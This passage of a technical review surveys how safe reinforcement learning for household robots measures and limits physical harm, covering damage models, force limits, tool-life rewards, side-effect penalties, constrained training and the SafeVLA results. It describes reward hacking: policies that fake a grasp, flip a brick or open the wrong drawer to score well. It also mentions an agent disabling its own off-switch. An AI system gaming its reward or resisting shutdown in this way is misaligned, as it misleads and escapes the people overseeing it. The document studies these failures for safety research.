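Older benchmarks for safe RL record harm without modelling physical damage. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated environments in which a simple robot drives or walks to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box. Each environment has a reward for the task and a separate cost for harm, and the designer decides what incurs a cost. According to the project's documentation, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, the middle difficulty level of the goal task contains a vase that the robot can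 hit without penalty, but at the highest level the robot has to avoid vases.

Ray and colleagues recommend three measures: how well the final policy does the task, whether it keeps its costs within the limits, and the average cost over the whole of training. A safe completion rate leaves out the third because it covers only the finished policy. A robot that broke a hundred plates while learning and none afterwards could still have a perfect safe completion rate. Those breakages don't matter in simulation, but they do when a physical robot trains with real plates.

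*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Safety Gym, has a longer list of harms. A robot incurs a "cost", the measure of harm, when it touches a pillar, enters a hazardous area, or touches or moves a vase. Other costs depend on the robot's speed. Task reward does not measure this harm. Policies trained on task reward alone with PPO, a standard RL algorithm, had total costs between 1.3 and 33 times the permitted limit across 20 navigation tasks.

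Safety-Gymnasium's rules for manipulation are much narrower. In its hand tasks, one robot hand throws a ball and another catches it. The cost is 1 at any step when a particular joint of the forefinger bends sideways by more than 10 degrees, although the joint can physically reach 20. A stricter version adds limits on two more joints of the same finger. These limits could represent the need to protect fragile joints, but a hand that slams into the other incurs no cost as long as those joints stay within them. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their environments do not cover every kind of constraint and that results may not carry over to complex real applications.

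*ReDMan* (Geng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) aims more broadly to prevent damage to a robot hand, the object it handles and the surroundings. Its simulated tasks include Jenga, where pulling out one block carelessly can bring down the tower, so harm depends on the state of the object rather than the angle of a finger. Balaji and colleagues nevertheless group ReDMan with benchmarks that define safety through constraints written for each task, instead of a general model of damage. In their own model, the threshold is attached to the laptop, so the same values apply whether the robot is pouring water or dusting the desk.

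### Adding up contact force

Another approach is to limit the total force a robot exerts during an attempt. *ManiSkill-HAB* (Shukla, Tao and Su, 2024) simulates a wheeled robot with one arm that tidies an apartment, prepares groceries and sets a table. It adds up the robot's collision force over every step and counts the attempt as a failure once the total passes 5,000 newtons for picking up an object, 7,500 for placing one, or 10,000 for opening or closing a fridge or drawer.

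Collisions were a common reason for failure. In the groceries task, the gripper can hold a box of crackers only across its narrowest side. In the training apartments, an RL policy trained on all nine objects picked up the box in 11.5% of attempts and exceeded the force limit in 60.6%. A policy trained only on the cracker box succeeded in 52% and exceeded the limit in 25%, because it had learned the box's shape.

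Total force doesn't correspond closely to damage, however. An attempt lasts 200 steps, so a steady 25 newtons per step uses up the 5,000-newton limit without harming anything robust, while a single blow of 4,900 newtons stays within it. *ManiSkill-HAB* also tests a limit of 1,400 newtons, taken from research on industrial safety, which lowered success by 5–20% depending on the task. This limit is stricter than a cap of 1,400 newtons on any one contact, since any step above 1,400 newtons also puts the total over the limit. But it would still permit a blow many times harder than the 15 newtons at which Balaji and colleagues' wineglass starts to break.

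*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) criticises summed costs on similar grounds, because they treat a few severe events and many mild ones as equal. It proposes a measure based on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, which distinguishes a robot that keeps leaning on something from one that brushes against it now and then. This measure would still give a low score to a single blow that shatters a glass, because the blow is over in one or two steps. DamageSim handles this case better because it ignores force below the threshold, however long it lasts, and counts every newton above it.

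The force total also leaves out damage that happens after the robot lets go. Shukla and colleagues found that their RL policies for placing groceries succeeded about equally often by releasing the object within 15 cm of its goal and by dropping it from further away. The simulator does not model breakage, so a drop that would break a real object can still count as a success.

An imitation policy trained only on demonstrations of careful placing dropped about one object for every three it placed in the training apartments. Its success rate was 46%, compared with 49% for a policy trained only on demonstrations of dropping. Filtering the demonstrations changed the robot's behavior but did not eliminate dropping.

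### How far to trust a health score

The parameters in DamageSim are judgements, and some look arbitrary. A beer bottle has the same 15-newton threshold as a wineglass, while a wine bottle has a threshold of 50 newtons. Balaji and colleagues present the values as a proxy for unsafe contact, not as measured properties of materials, and advise users to start with the values for a similar object and adjust them. This makes new objects easy to add, but two laboratories could get different safe completion rates for the same policy if they chose different values.

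Even with a correct threshold, the measured damage would depend on the simulator's contact forces. The 4 kg impact worked out earlier peaked at 224 newtons on a stiff contact and at 71 on a soft one. DamageSim's microwave has a threshold of 100 newtons and loses one health point per newton above it. If the whole force counts as impact, the microwave would lose all its health in one step at the peak with the stiff setting, and none with the soft one. A developer who softens contacts to make the simulation run smoothly could therefore make a policy that hits objects hard look safe.

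The measured damage also depends on the length of a simulation step, because the formula subtracts damage at each step without including the step's duration. For the same steady squeeze, a simulator that takes 200 steps a second would remove health twice as fast as one that takes 100, unless someone adjusts the scale.

The same damage model is used to penalize a policy during RL training and to test it afterward, so a policy can improve its score by causing harm that the model doesn't count. For example, because the model gives low weight to impacts on the robot, a policy could learn to bump its arm against sturdy furniture with little penalty. The safe completion rates after RL show that the policies avoided what DamageSim counts as damage, which may leave out some damage that the kitchen's owner would count.

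The model also leaves the physics unchanged when something breaks. A wineglass at zero health stays in one piece, so the robot has no shards to avoid. The glass also can't lose any more health, so the score is the same whether the robot stops after breaking it or keeps hitting it.

The test on the physical Franka arm is the best evidence that the score corresponds to real harm. The imitation policy trained without damage information behaved unsafely in 75% of its 20 trials, for example by spilling on the laptop or toppling a fragile object. The policy trained on filtered demonstrations behaved unsafely in 15% of its trials.

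Even with so few trials, the gap is too large to attribute to chance. The 95% confidence interval is about 51% to 91% for the first rate and about 3% to 38% for the second. However, the experimenters judged damage by eye, so they could not have noticed a hidden crack or strain on the arm's joints. The result supports using the health score to sort careful demonstrations from careless ones, but the individual thresholds have not been checked. The three policies trained by RL with the damage penalty ran only in simulation.

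## What the reward leaves out: penalties, tool wear and side effects

The weight w in Balaji and colleagues' damage penalty sets how much task reward each point of damage cancels out.

### The price of a point of damage

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 for each success and a penalty of w for each point of damage. A rough method succeeds 95% of the time and causes an expected 20 points of damage per attempt. A careful method succeeds 80% of the time and causes an expected 1 point. The average reward per attempt is then 9.5 − 20w for the rough method, 8 − w for the careful one, and 0 if the robot stays still.

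| w | Rough | Careful | Staying still | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.5 | 7.95 | 0 | Rough |
| 0.1 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 0 | Careful |
| 1 | −10.5 | 7 | 0 | Careful |
| 10 | −190.5 | −2 | 0 | Staying still |

The careful method scores highest when w is between about 0.079 and 8. This range is wide, but the developer doesn't know the success rates or the damage before training, and they differ from task to task. If the careful method succeeded only 60% of the time, w would have to exceed 0.18, so a weight of 0.1 would favour the rough method.

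Expected damage also doesn't show how the harm is distributed across attempts. The rough method might do 20 points of damage to an object on every attempt, or destroy it on one attempt in five, and the average reward would be the same. An alternative is to set a limit on harm instead of penalizing it, which changes how training works.

The weight also causes a problem early in training, when the robot is bad at the task. If an untrained policy succeeds 2% of the time and causes 10 points of damage per attempt, its average reward is 0.2 − 10w, which is negative for any w above 0.02. Every weight that would eventually favour the careful method therefore makes the robot's first attempts score lower than staying still. The policy may stop touching things before it finds the careful method.

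Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot hand to press a block with more than 5 newtons, for a reward of 1. They penalized sudden increases in force, using a formula that penalizes small increases very little. Going from 0 to 5 newtons in one step brings a penalty of about 5, while getting there in five steps of 1 newton brings a total penalty of about 0.6. A gentle press would thus have earned about 0.4 overall. In simulation, policies trained with this penalty never found the gentle press and learned to avoid all contact. Policies trained without the penalty learned the task quickly but hit the block hard.

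The researchers solved this with a bonus for surprise. A separate set of networks learned to predict the penalty, and the policy earned extra reward when the prediction was wrong, provided the penalty was small, which encouraged light touches. The policies learned to press gently about as quickly as policies trained without a penalty learned to press hard. A more common bonus, for any surprising movement, did not work because it led the hand to try unusual poses with little touching.

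They also simulated a fragile block that broke if the force rose by more than 3 newtons in one step. The reward was 5 for a successful press and -0.5 for breaking the block. With only these two rewards, policies broke the block a few times and then avoided the block. A penalty that applies only at breakage is zero for any gentler touch, however close that touch came to causing damage. Adding the graded force penalty helped, and adding the surprise bonus as well helped more.

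The results were similar on a physical Shadow hand pressing a foam block. Training failed with the force penalty alone but worked when the surprise bonus was added. Each method had three training runs, each taking about 21 minutes of robot time. Pressing foam is much simpler than using a tool, however, and the bonus suits it unusually well because the whole task is making contact.

### Making a tool last

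A force penalty can also protect the robot's own parts. *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (2025) describes a one-legged hopping robot whose ankle gear broke on landing. After the researchers penalized the load on the gears, the robot landed on a corner of its foot and rolled, and the estimated peak torque fell from about 21 to 17 newton-metres.

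Tools often fail more gradually, through thousands of loads that would each be harmless alone. Wu, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Prolonging Tool Life*, trained policies by RL to make a tool survive as many uses as possible. No sensor measures a tool's remaining life, so they estimated it after each simulated attempt in four steps:

1. *Finite element analysis* divides a computer model of the tool into many small elements. From the forces on the tool, it calculates the stress inside each element over time. Stress is force per unit of area.
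2. *Rainflow counting* breaks each element's irregular stress history into separate load cycles and groups them by size.
3. *Miner's rule* adds up the damage. A material curve, N = a(Δσ)^−b, gives the number of cycles N of size Δσ that the element can survive, where a and b come from tests of the material. If an attempt contains n₁ cycles of one size and n₂ of another, the damage is D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂, and so on for further sizes. In theory, the element fails when D reaches 1.
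4. The remaining life of each element is η = 1/D − 1, and the tool's remaining life is that of its weakest element.

Suppose an element can survive 1,000 large stress cycles or 100,000 small ones, and one attempt puts it through 2 large cycles and 10 small ones. The damage is 2/1,000 + 10/100,000 = 0.0021, so the element should last about 475 more attempts like this one. The two large cycles cause 95% of the damage, so a policy reduces damage most by avoiding the highest stresses.

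The researchers gave a reward for the tool's remaining life only when the robot completed the task, because otherwise it could have received the reward by never using the tool. The estimate of remaining life is available only at the end of an attempt, so they also assigned part of the reward to earlier steps. In the 20-step pushing task, each step received 5% less than the step after it.

This reward was hard to scale in advance because some tools last far longer than others. The researchers kept the remaining tool life from up to 500 recent successful attempts and used the 5th and 95th percentiles as the bottom and top of the scale. If these were 100 and 500 uses, a remaining life of 300 would earn 0.5. As the policy improved, the scale moved up, and the same remaining life earned less. The researchers moved the limits gradually so that one unusual attempt could not disrupt training.

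They also tried a fixed reward of 1 − 1/η. It extended tool life less than adaptive scaling did on all four tools, probably because the reward barely changes when tool life is long. A life of 100 uses gives a reward of 0.99 and a life of 1,000 gives 0.999, so making the tool last ten times longer adds only 0.009. Adaptive scaling solves this problem, but it sets the difference in reward between a poor and a good tool life at about one point, whether or not that suits the task.

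#### What the policies changed

In the main simulated task, a UR5e arm used a tool to push a 2 kg cylinder across carpet to a target. The researchers tried four tool shapes and ran 100 trials with each. Compared with policies trained on the task reward alone, the new policies multiplied the average estimated tool life by 1.33 to 8.01, and the cylinder ended up about as close to the target. The policies had learned to push with the thicker parts of the tool. In a second task, the arm had to press a door handle and pull the door open. Tool life rose by factors of 4.61 and 6.49 for the two tools tested, and every attempt opened the door.

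Wu and colleagues also trained policies to minimize the torque at the end of the arm, which a robot can measure directly. This extended the life of three of the four tools, but it did badly on the second and extended the fourth tool's life much less than the stress-based reward did. Under these policies, the robot sometimes pushed with a part of the tool where the external load was low but the internal stress was high.

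The formula for stress in a bending bar shows how this can happen. Under the same bending load, a bar half as thick has four times the stress. If a robot halves the load but moves it to a section half as thick, the stress there is twice what it was in the thicker section. A torque sensor at the wrist would record a lower load even though the tool would wear out sooner.

The researchers then ran the policies on a physical robot until the tools broke. They 3D-printed the tools in plastic and cut small notches in them so they would break sooner. Each figure below is the average number of successful uses over three trials.

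| Task and tool | Task reward only | With tool-life reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing, tool 1 | 844 | 1,682 | 1.99 times |
| Pushing, tool 2 | 281 | Over 900 | Over 3 times |
| Door, tool 1 | 611 | Over 1,900 | Over 3 times |
| Door, tool 2 | 522 | 824 | 1.57 times |

Where the table says "over", the researchers stopped testing before the tool broke. Tool life improved in all four cases, and in the pushing task the tools broke close to where the simulation had predicted. The simulation was less accurate about the size of the gain. It predicted that the second tool on the door would last 6.49 times as long, but the real tools lasted only 1.57 times as long. The estimate therefore seems good enough to identify a tool's weak points, but not to decide when to replace it.

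The method needs a separate policy for each task and tool, and a policy does not adapt as its tool weakens. The method also counts only damage from repeated stress, so it would miss a blade going blunt. The reward does not protect the cylinder or the door handle.

### Harm that nobody listed

Amodei, Olah and colleagues described harms that a reward does not account for in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). In one example, a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase stands in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but nobody can list everything in a home that a robot should leave alone.

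A general damage model, such as the health score of Balaji and colleagues, covers many more cases but still misses some. That score covers force, heat and liquid. A robot could push a crate into a corner where nobody can get hold of it, or tip sorted screws into one bin, without reducing any object's health. Better sensing would not be enough to prevent such side effects. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) gives the example of a robot that can observe a scratch it has made on a wall but has no information that the scratch is unwanted.

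Amodei and colleagues suggested a general penalty for changing the environment. It has to allow some change, because many tasks require it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. They subtract a penalty β · d(s; s′) from the reward at each step, where s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state, d measures the difference between them, and β is a weight like w.

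#### Two ways to measure lost options

*Relative reachability* measures how many states the robot can no longer bring about:

d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

R(s; x) measures how easily the robot can get from state s to state x. It is 1 if the robot is already there, γᴺ if it needs N steps, and 0 if it can never get there. The discount γ is at most 1.

In a room with two vases, each intact or broken, and five places where the robot can stand, there are 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 states. With γ set to 1, breaking one vase puts 10 of them out of reach, which gives a penalty of 0.5. Breaking both puts 15 out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75. A simpler measure, which only checks whether the robot can return to the baseline state, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so a robot that had broken one vase would get no further penalty for breaking the second.

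Relative reachability penalizes breaking two vases more than breaking one, but each further vase adds only half as much to the penalty as the one before, so the tenth would add less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could reduce this problem if people supplied the weights.

*Attainable utility preservation* replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the robot a set of extra reward functions, R₁, R₂ and so on, which can be random. Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the robot could still collect under R_i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The method changes the task reward R to

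R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / ΣQ_i(s, ∅)

Breaking a useful object makes many goals harder to achieve, so it incurs a large penalty even if none of those goals involves that object directly. Turner and colleagues made the formula penalize gains in ability as well as losses because a robot that disabled its own off-switch would become better able to pursue most goals, and its designers would lose the chance to correct it.

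#### Tests in grid worlds

Both groups tested their penalties in gridworlds, small simulated boards where an agent moves one square at a time. In one gridworld, from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), the agent has to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route pushes the box into a corner where the agent can never get it out. In the tests by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent without a penalty took that route. Agents with either of the two penalties took a slightly longer route that left the box movable.

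The choice of baseline mattered as much as the formula. When Krakovna and colleagues compared each state with the starting state, the agent took a plate of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it, because eating it was an irreversible change. They then compared each state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, and rewarded the agent for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so keeping it intact counted as a change. With most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

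A *stepwise* baseline removed both problems by comparing each state with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. This baseline needs a forecast of delayed effects. Without one, the agent would not be penalized for placing a vase on a moving belt, because the vase is still intact one step later.

A penalty that compares the effects of a robot's actions with those of doing nothing depends on what "doing nothing" means. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which crashes if the driver does nothing. The penalty would not discourage spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, if doing nothing means cutting the power to a robot arm that is holding a glass, and the gripper then opens, the robot gets no penalty for dropping the glass, because the glass would have fallen anyway.

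#### Why it is hard to move these penalties to a kitchen

The penalty's weight is still hard to choose. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β for each penalty and chose the one that scored best on a measure the agent could not observe, which already counted the side effect as bad. A developer with such a measure for a kitchen could put it straight into the reward. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which requires no such measure. In their tests, finishing the task ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any of the extra goals. The resulting penalty reduced the net reward for finishing to 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, this was negative and agents never finished, just as staying still beats both the rough and the careful method when w is above 8.

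Turner and colleagues argue that even random goals offer some protection, because most goals depend on the same things, such as room to move and working equipment. Five random goals were enough in their tests. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, later used a single random goal in larger simulated worlds, and the agent avoided many side effects with a modest loss in task performance.

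Exact relative reachability does not scale, because it compares every pair of states. Twenty objects with ten possible positions each give 10²⁰ states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a representative sample of states. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) proposes learning from experience which changes are hard to reverse and penalizing those. All of these methods depend on what the robot observes. If the robot's state does not include the vase, breaking it does not affect the penalty.

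Researchers are still building on attainable utility preservation, for example in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026). However, no published work seems to have tested either of the two penalties on a physical robot. A simpler option is to change the robot's surroundings. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021), people made small changes that limited the side effects without interfering with the task. For a robot pouring water, that could mean moving the laptop.

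### Rewards that a robot can earn without doing the task

A reward can also fail to describe the task. Two well-known examples, both in simulation, date from 2017. In one, people watched video clips of a robot hand and chose those that looked more like grasping. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. In the other, a robot had to stack one toy brick on another and earned reward for the height of the first brick's bottom face. It flipped the brick upside down, which raised that face without lifting the brick.

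A more recent failure is harder to notice because the robot also gets better at its task. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied *reward models*, networks that score a robot's attempt from camera images and a written instruction. They used a reward model called Robometer to train a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They counted an attempt as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and did not complete the task. For comparison, they trained other policies on a simulator signal that showed whether the middle drawer was open. They then ran the policies on a Franka arm without further training.

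| Training | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real arm: success | Real arm: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's signal | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with corrected images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training with Robometer produced 14.2 percentage points more wrong-drawer failures on the real arm than training on the simulator's signal (95% interval about 4 to 25 points), although the success rate alone suggested that the training had worked. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, had a similar effect in simulation. The failure count understates the problem because attempts in which the robot opened both drawers counted as successes. In simulation, these attempts were about 5 percentage points more common after training with Robometer.

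Robometer had also passed the usual accuracy check, in which a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But little happened in most of the failed attempts, which made them easy to recognize. Successes outscored wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for RL that keeps a policy close to its starting point. At the optimum, training multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(r/τ), where r is its reward and τ controls how far the policy may move, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a policy succeeds 17% of the time, opens the wrong drawer 14% of the time and achieves little the other 69% of the time, and the reward model scores these outcomes 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1. With τ = 0.5, successes rise to about 35% and wrong-drawer failures to about 23%.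 Wrong-drawer failures become more common even though successes score higher, because both gain probability from the low-scoring failures.

Researchers can therefore check a reward model before training, using only attempts by the starting policy. They tried this on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a particular cube with a decoy nearby, and predicted which of three arrangements would cause trouble. Training raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two.

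They correct this by redrawing the images with every object the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, then scoring the attempt again. An attempt that opened only the wrong drawer now looks like one in which nothing happened. This nearly eliminated the increase in wrong-drawer failures. However, the correction removes the credit for moving the wrong object without adding a penalty. If the arm knocks over a glass on the way to the drawer, the glass is upright again in the corrected images, so the accident doesn't affect the score.

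## Training under a limit on harm

The right weight for a damage penalty is hard to choose in advance, but a developer can often say how much damage would be acceptable. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the developer keeps the task reward, records harm as a separate cost, and sets a budget d for the expected total cost:

maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J(π) is the expected return, as before. J_C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] is the expected discounted cost. A robot can have several costs, each with its own budget.

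The rough method from the earlier example earns 9.5 per attempt from the task and causes 20 points of damage. The careful one earns 8 and causes 1. With a budget of 5 points, the rough method is over the limit, while the careful one leaves 4 points unused. The policy that earns the most within the budget uses the rough method in 4 attempts out of 19 and the careful one in the other 15. Its average damage is then 5, and its average task reward is about 8.3. Kushwaha and colleagues cite a general result by the mathematician Eitan Altman, that the best policy under such constraints may have to choose its actions at random. Because the budget allows damage up to the limit, training pushes the policy to use all of it if causing damage saves effort.

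### A penalty that adjusts itself

The usual way to train under a budget is the *Lagrangian method*, which combines the two quantities into one:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ, which is zero or more, sets how much each point of harm lowers L. Suppose that for each policy, λ takes the value that makes L smallest. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, so raising λ lowers L without limit. If the policy is within budget, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the task reward. The policy with the highest L is therefore the one that earns the most task reward within the budget.

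In practice, the algorithm works from the other side. For a fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so finding the best policy is ordinary RL with the reward r − λc. The algorithm then adjusts λ. L changes with λ at the rate d − J_C, and λ is supposed to make L small, so each update moves it the opposite way:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Here η is a step size. The penalty weight rises when harm exceeds the limit and falls when harm is below it. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the weight from going negative, which would reward harm.

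Suppose the penalty λ is 0.05 per point of damage and the step size η is 0.002. The rough method then scores 8.5 and the careful one 7.95, so the policy uses the rough method and causes 20 points of damage. The update raises λ to 0.05 + 0.002 × (20 − 5) = 0.08. The two methods tie at about 0.079, so the policy switches to the careful method, which causes 1 point of damage. The next update lowers λ to 0.08 + 0.002 × (1 − 5) = 0.072, and the policy switches back. Over many updates, the policy uses the rough method 4 times in 19, so the damage averages 5 points, which meets the limit. But the damage at each update is either 20 points or 1, and a developer who stops training while the policy uses the rough method keeps a policy that causes 20.

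A neural network changes more gradually, but its cost still tends to swing. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling. It peaks just as the cost reaches the limit, and the robot is then more cautious than it needs to be until the multiplier falls again. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes two modifications. PID-Lagrangian uses a standard scheme from control engineering to adjust the multiplier according to the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing, as well as the sum of past violations. CRPO drops the multiplier and alternates between updates that raise the reward and updates that lower the cost.

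At any moment, the policy trains on a penalized reward, as it would with a fixed penalty, but the weight on the penalty is a multiplier that changes during training. If the careful method succeeded less often than the developer expected, a fixed weight could turn out too low, whereas the multiplier would keep rising until the careful method scored best. The multiplier also gives an untrained policy a way out of doing nothing. A policy that breaks things will drive the multiplier up until staying still scores best, but staying still causes no harm, so the multiplier falls and the robot tries again.

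### Equal averages, unequal harm

The main weakness of the limit is that it applies to the expected total harm. Suppose one policy causes 1 unit of harm in 10% of attempts, and another causes 100 units in 0.1% of attempts. Both have an expected harm of 0.1 per attempt, so a limit of 0.1 permits both, even though in 10,000 attempts the first leaves about 1,000 scratches and the second causes about ten serious accidents.

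Rare harm also disrupts training. If each update of the multiplier uses 32 attempts, about 97% of updates for the second policy will contain no harm, so the multiplier drifts down. When a disaster occurs, the average harm for that batch is at least 3.1, or 31 times the limit, and the multiplier jumps.

One remedy is to cap the cost c(s, a) at every step. A cap of 10 would permit the scratches but rule out the disasters. Kushwaha and colleagues give a motor's torque limit as an example of a per-step limit. In training, a developer can approximate such a cap by ending the attempt at the first violation with a heavy penalty. But the penalty counts only in proportion to its probability, so a policy that rarely violates the cap may still have the highest expected reward. To rule out violations entirely, the developer needs a safety filter outside the policy.

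A second remedy is to put the limit on the worst attempts. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average harm over a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. The choice of share matters a great deal:

| Attempts included in the average | Harm of 1 in 10% of attempts | Harm of 100 in 0.1% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Worst 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Worst 1% | 1 | 10 |
| Worst 0.1% | 1 | 100 |

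With the tail set at 10% of attempts, the tail measure distinguishes the two policies no better than the plain average does. At 0.1% it separates them clearly, but the estimate from a sample of 1,000 attempts then depends on a single attempt.

The third remedy, used in Sauté RL and also summarized in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, adds the remaining safety budget to the state the policy observes. Any harm is deducted from the budget, and once it runs out, the robot receives a penalty instead of the task reward. A robot that has used 4 of its 5 points can therefore learn to finish the attempt more gently, which an ordinary policy could not do because it has no record of its earlier harm. This makes the budget apply to each attempt instead of the average over attempts. It cannot prevent a first blow that uses 100 points, since the deduction comes after the blow.

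### SafeVLA

The largest test of Lagrangian training on a household robot used a VLA and ran almost entirely in simulation. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a robot that drives through houses and has an arm. The robot had to find an object, pick up an object in front of it, or do both to fetch one. At each step the policy chose one of 20 commands, such as driving 20 cm, turning 30 degrees, moving the arm 2 cm or picking something up. Because picking up was a single command, the policy could not control how hard the gripper squeezed.

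A policy cannot learn to avoid a hazard that it never meets. The researchers therefore trained it across a collection of 150,000 computer-generated houses, stocked from a library of 800,000 objects, and made sure that five kinds of hazard came up. A program checked for each:

- *Corners*: the robot collides in a spot where few of the surrounding points are reachable.
- *Blind spots*: it hits something that is out of view now but was visible a short time ago.
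- *Fragile collections*: it disturbs items in a dense cluster.
- *Critical points*: it disturbs an object that was about to fall, such as a knife on the edge of a table. The program finds these by giving every object a tiny push and recording which ones move.
- *Dangerous equipment*: it touches something like a gas canister or a lit stove.

Each violation counts as 1, so scraping a door frame counts the same as knocking a knife to the floor. A hazard that develops over several steps is counted at the last step. The training algorithm adds the five counts together and applies one multiplier to the sum, so less scraping can make up for more contact with stoves.

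An earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, defined only two costs. The first was 1 for moving one object and 2 for moving several, and the second was for collisions that could damage the robot. Zhang and colleagues first wanted zero cost in every attempt, but found that RL could not solve that problem directly, so they limited the expected cost instead. Both versions report the same main improvement, so there is some doubt about which set of costs it is based on.

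#### Training and results

The researchers started from SPOC, a VLA that had learned by imitation in simulation. They trained it with the RL algorithm PPO for 15 million steps on finding or picking up objects and 25 million on fetching them. They compared it with FLaRe, which trains the same starting model by RL on task success alone. They set the budget at 20% of the cost FLaRe settled at. For finding objects, that cost was 11.6, so the budget was about 2.3.

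The multiplier started at 0.001 with a step size of 0.035. SPOC's cost on this task was 13.5, and a cost that high would raise the multiplier to about 0.39 in one update. The average cost usually fell below the budget within about a million steps and stayed there.

Another baseline, FLaRe-RS, reduced the reward by a fixed penalty of 1 for each violation. The table gives each method's success rate, followed by its average number of violations per attempt.

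| Method | Find | Pick up | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC (imitation) | 43.0%, 13.5 | 86.0%, 10.3 | 14.0%, 14.0 |
| FLaRe (task reward only) | 82.2%, 12.4 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 60.5%, 43.4 |
| FLaRe-RS (fixed penalty) | 75.0%, 4.8 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 45.0%, 18.2 |
| SafeVLA (adjusted penalty) | 86.5%, 1.9 | 92.8%, 0.4 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

The paper's main result is an 83.58% reduction in cost compared with FLaRe. This matches the fall in the three tasks' summed cost, from 62.8 to 10.3, so most of the reduction comes from fetching. The robot still committed about eight violations per fetch. Its success rate was about three points higher than FLaRe's on average, too small a difference to distinguish from chance with 171 to 200 test attempts per task. The robot therefore appears to have become much safer by these measures, with no visible loss in task performance.

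Zhang and colleagues also report that no attempt had a harm score above 10 after training, and that the worst score was 1/35 of FLaRe's worst. A maximum of 10 is hard to reconcile with an average of 8.1 on fetching, so these figures probably describe an easier task. If they hold for that task, the training lowered the worst scores as well as the average, though the budget did not require it to lower the worst ones.

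Two further experiments help explain the gain. In the first, the researchers tried several fixed penalties, and every one that met the cost limit gave a lower success rate than the adjusted multiplier. In the second, they kept the multiplier but trained in one-room scenes without the five hazards. The cost of finding objects rose from 1.9 to 5.0, slightly worse than with the fixed penalty, and success fell from 86.5% to 64.5%, so the choice of training scenes mattered at least as much as the algorithm.

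#### Mostly a better driver

A breakdown by hazard shows what kind of harm the training prevented. Its totals are close to those for finding objects.

| Hazard | FLaRe | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Corners | 7.79 | 0.54 |
| Blind spots | 3.73 | 1.09 |
| Fragile collections | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Critical points | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Corners and blind spots account for about 97% of the reduction. Disturbances of fragile and precarious objects also fell by large factors, but they were already rare. Contact with dangerous equipment was more frequent than under FLaRe, though less frequent than under the original imitation policy (0.22). The numbers are too small to call the difference from FLaRe a real increase, but a single multiplier on a summed cost would do little to prevent such an increase, because touching a stove adds no more to the sum than bumping a wall. Separate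 budgets or heavier weights for severe harm would address this, and Zhang and colleagues list severity weights as future work.

The small rows are the relevant ones for a robot that uses tools, and even those record only whether something moved or came into contact. None of the five costs measures force, so a firm tap counts the same as a blow that shatters the object.

### Successors that look ahead

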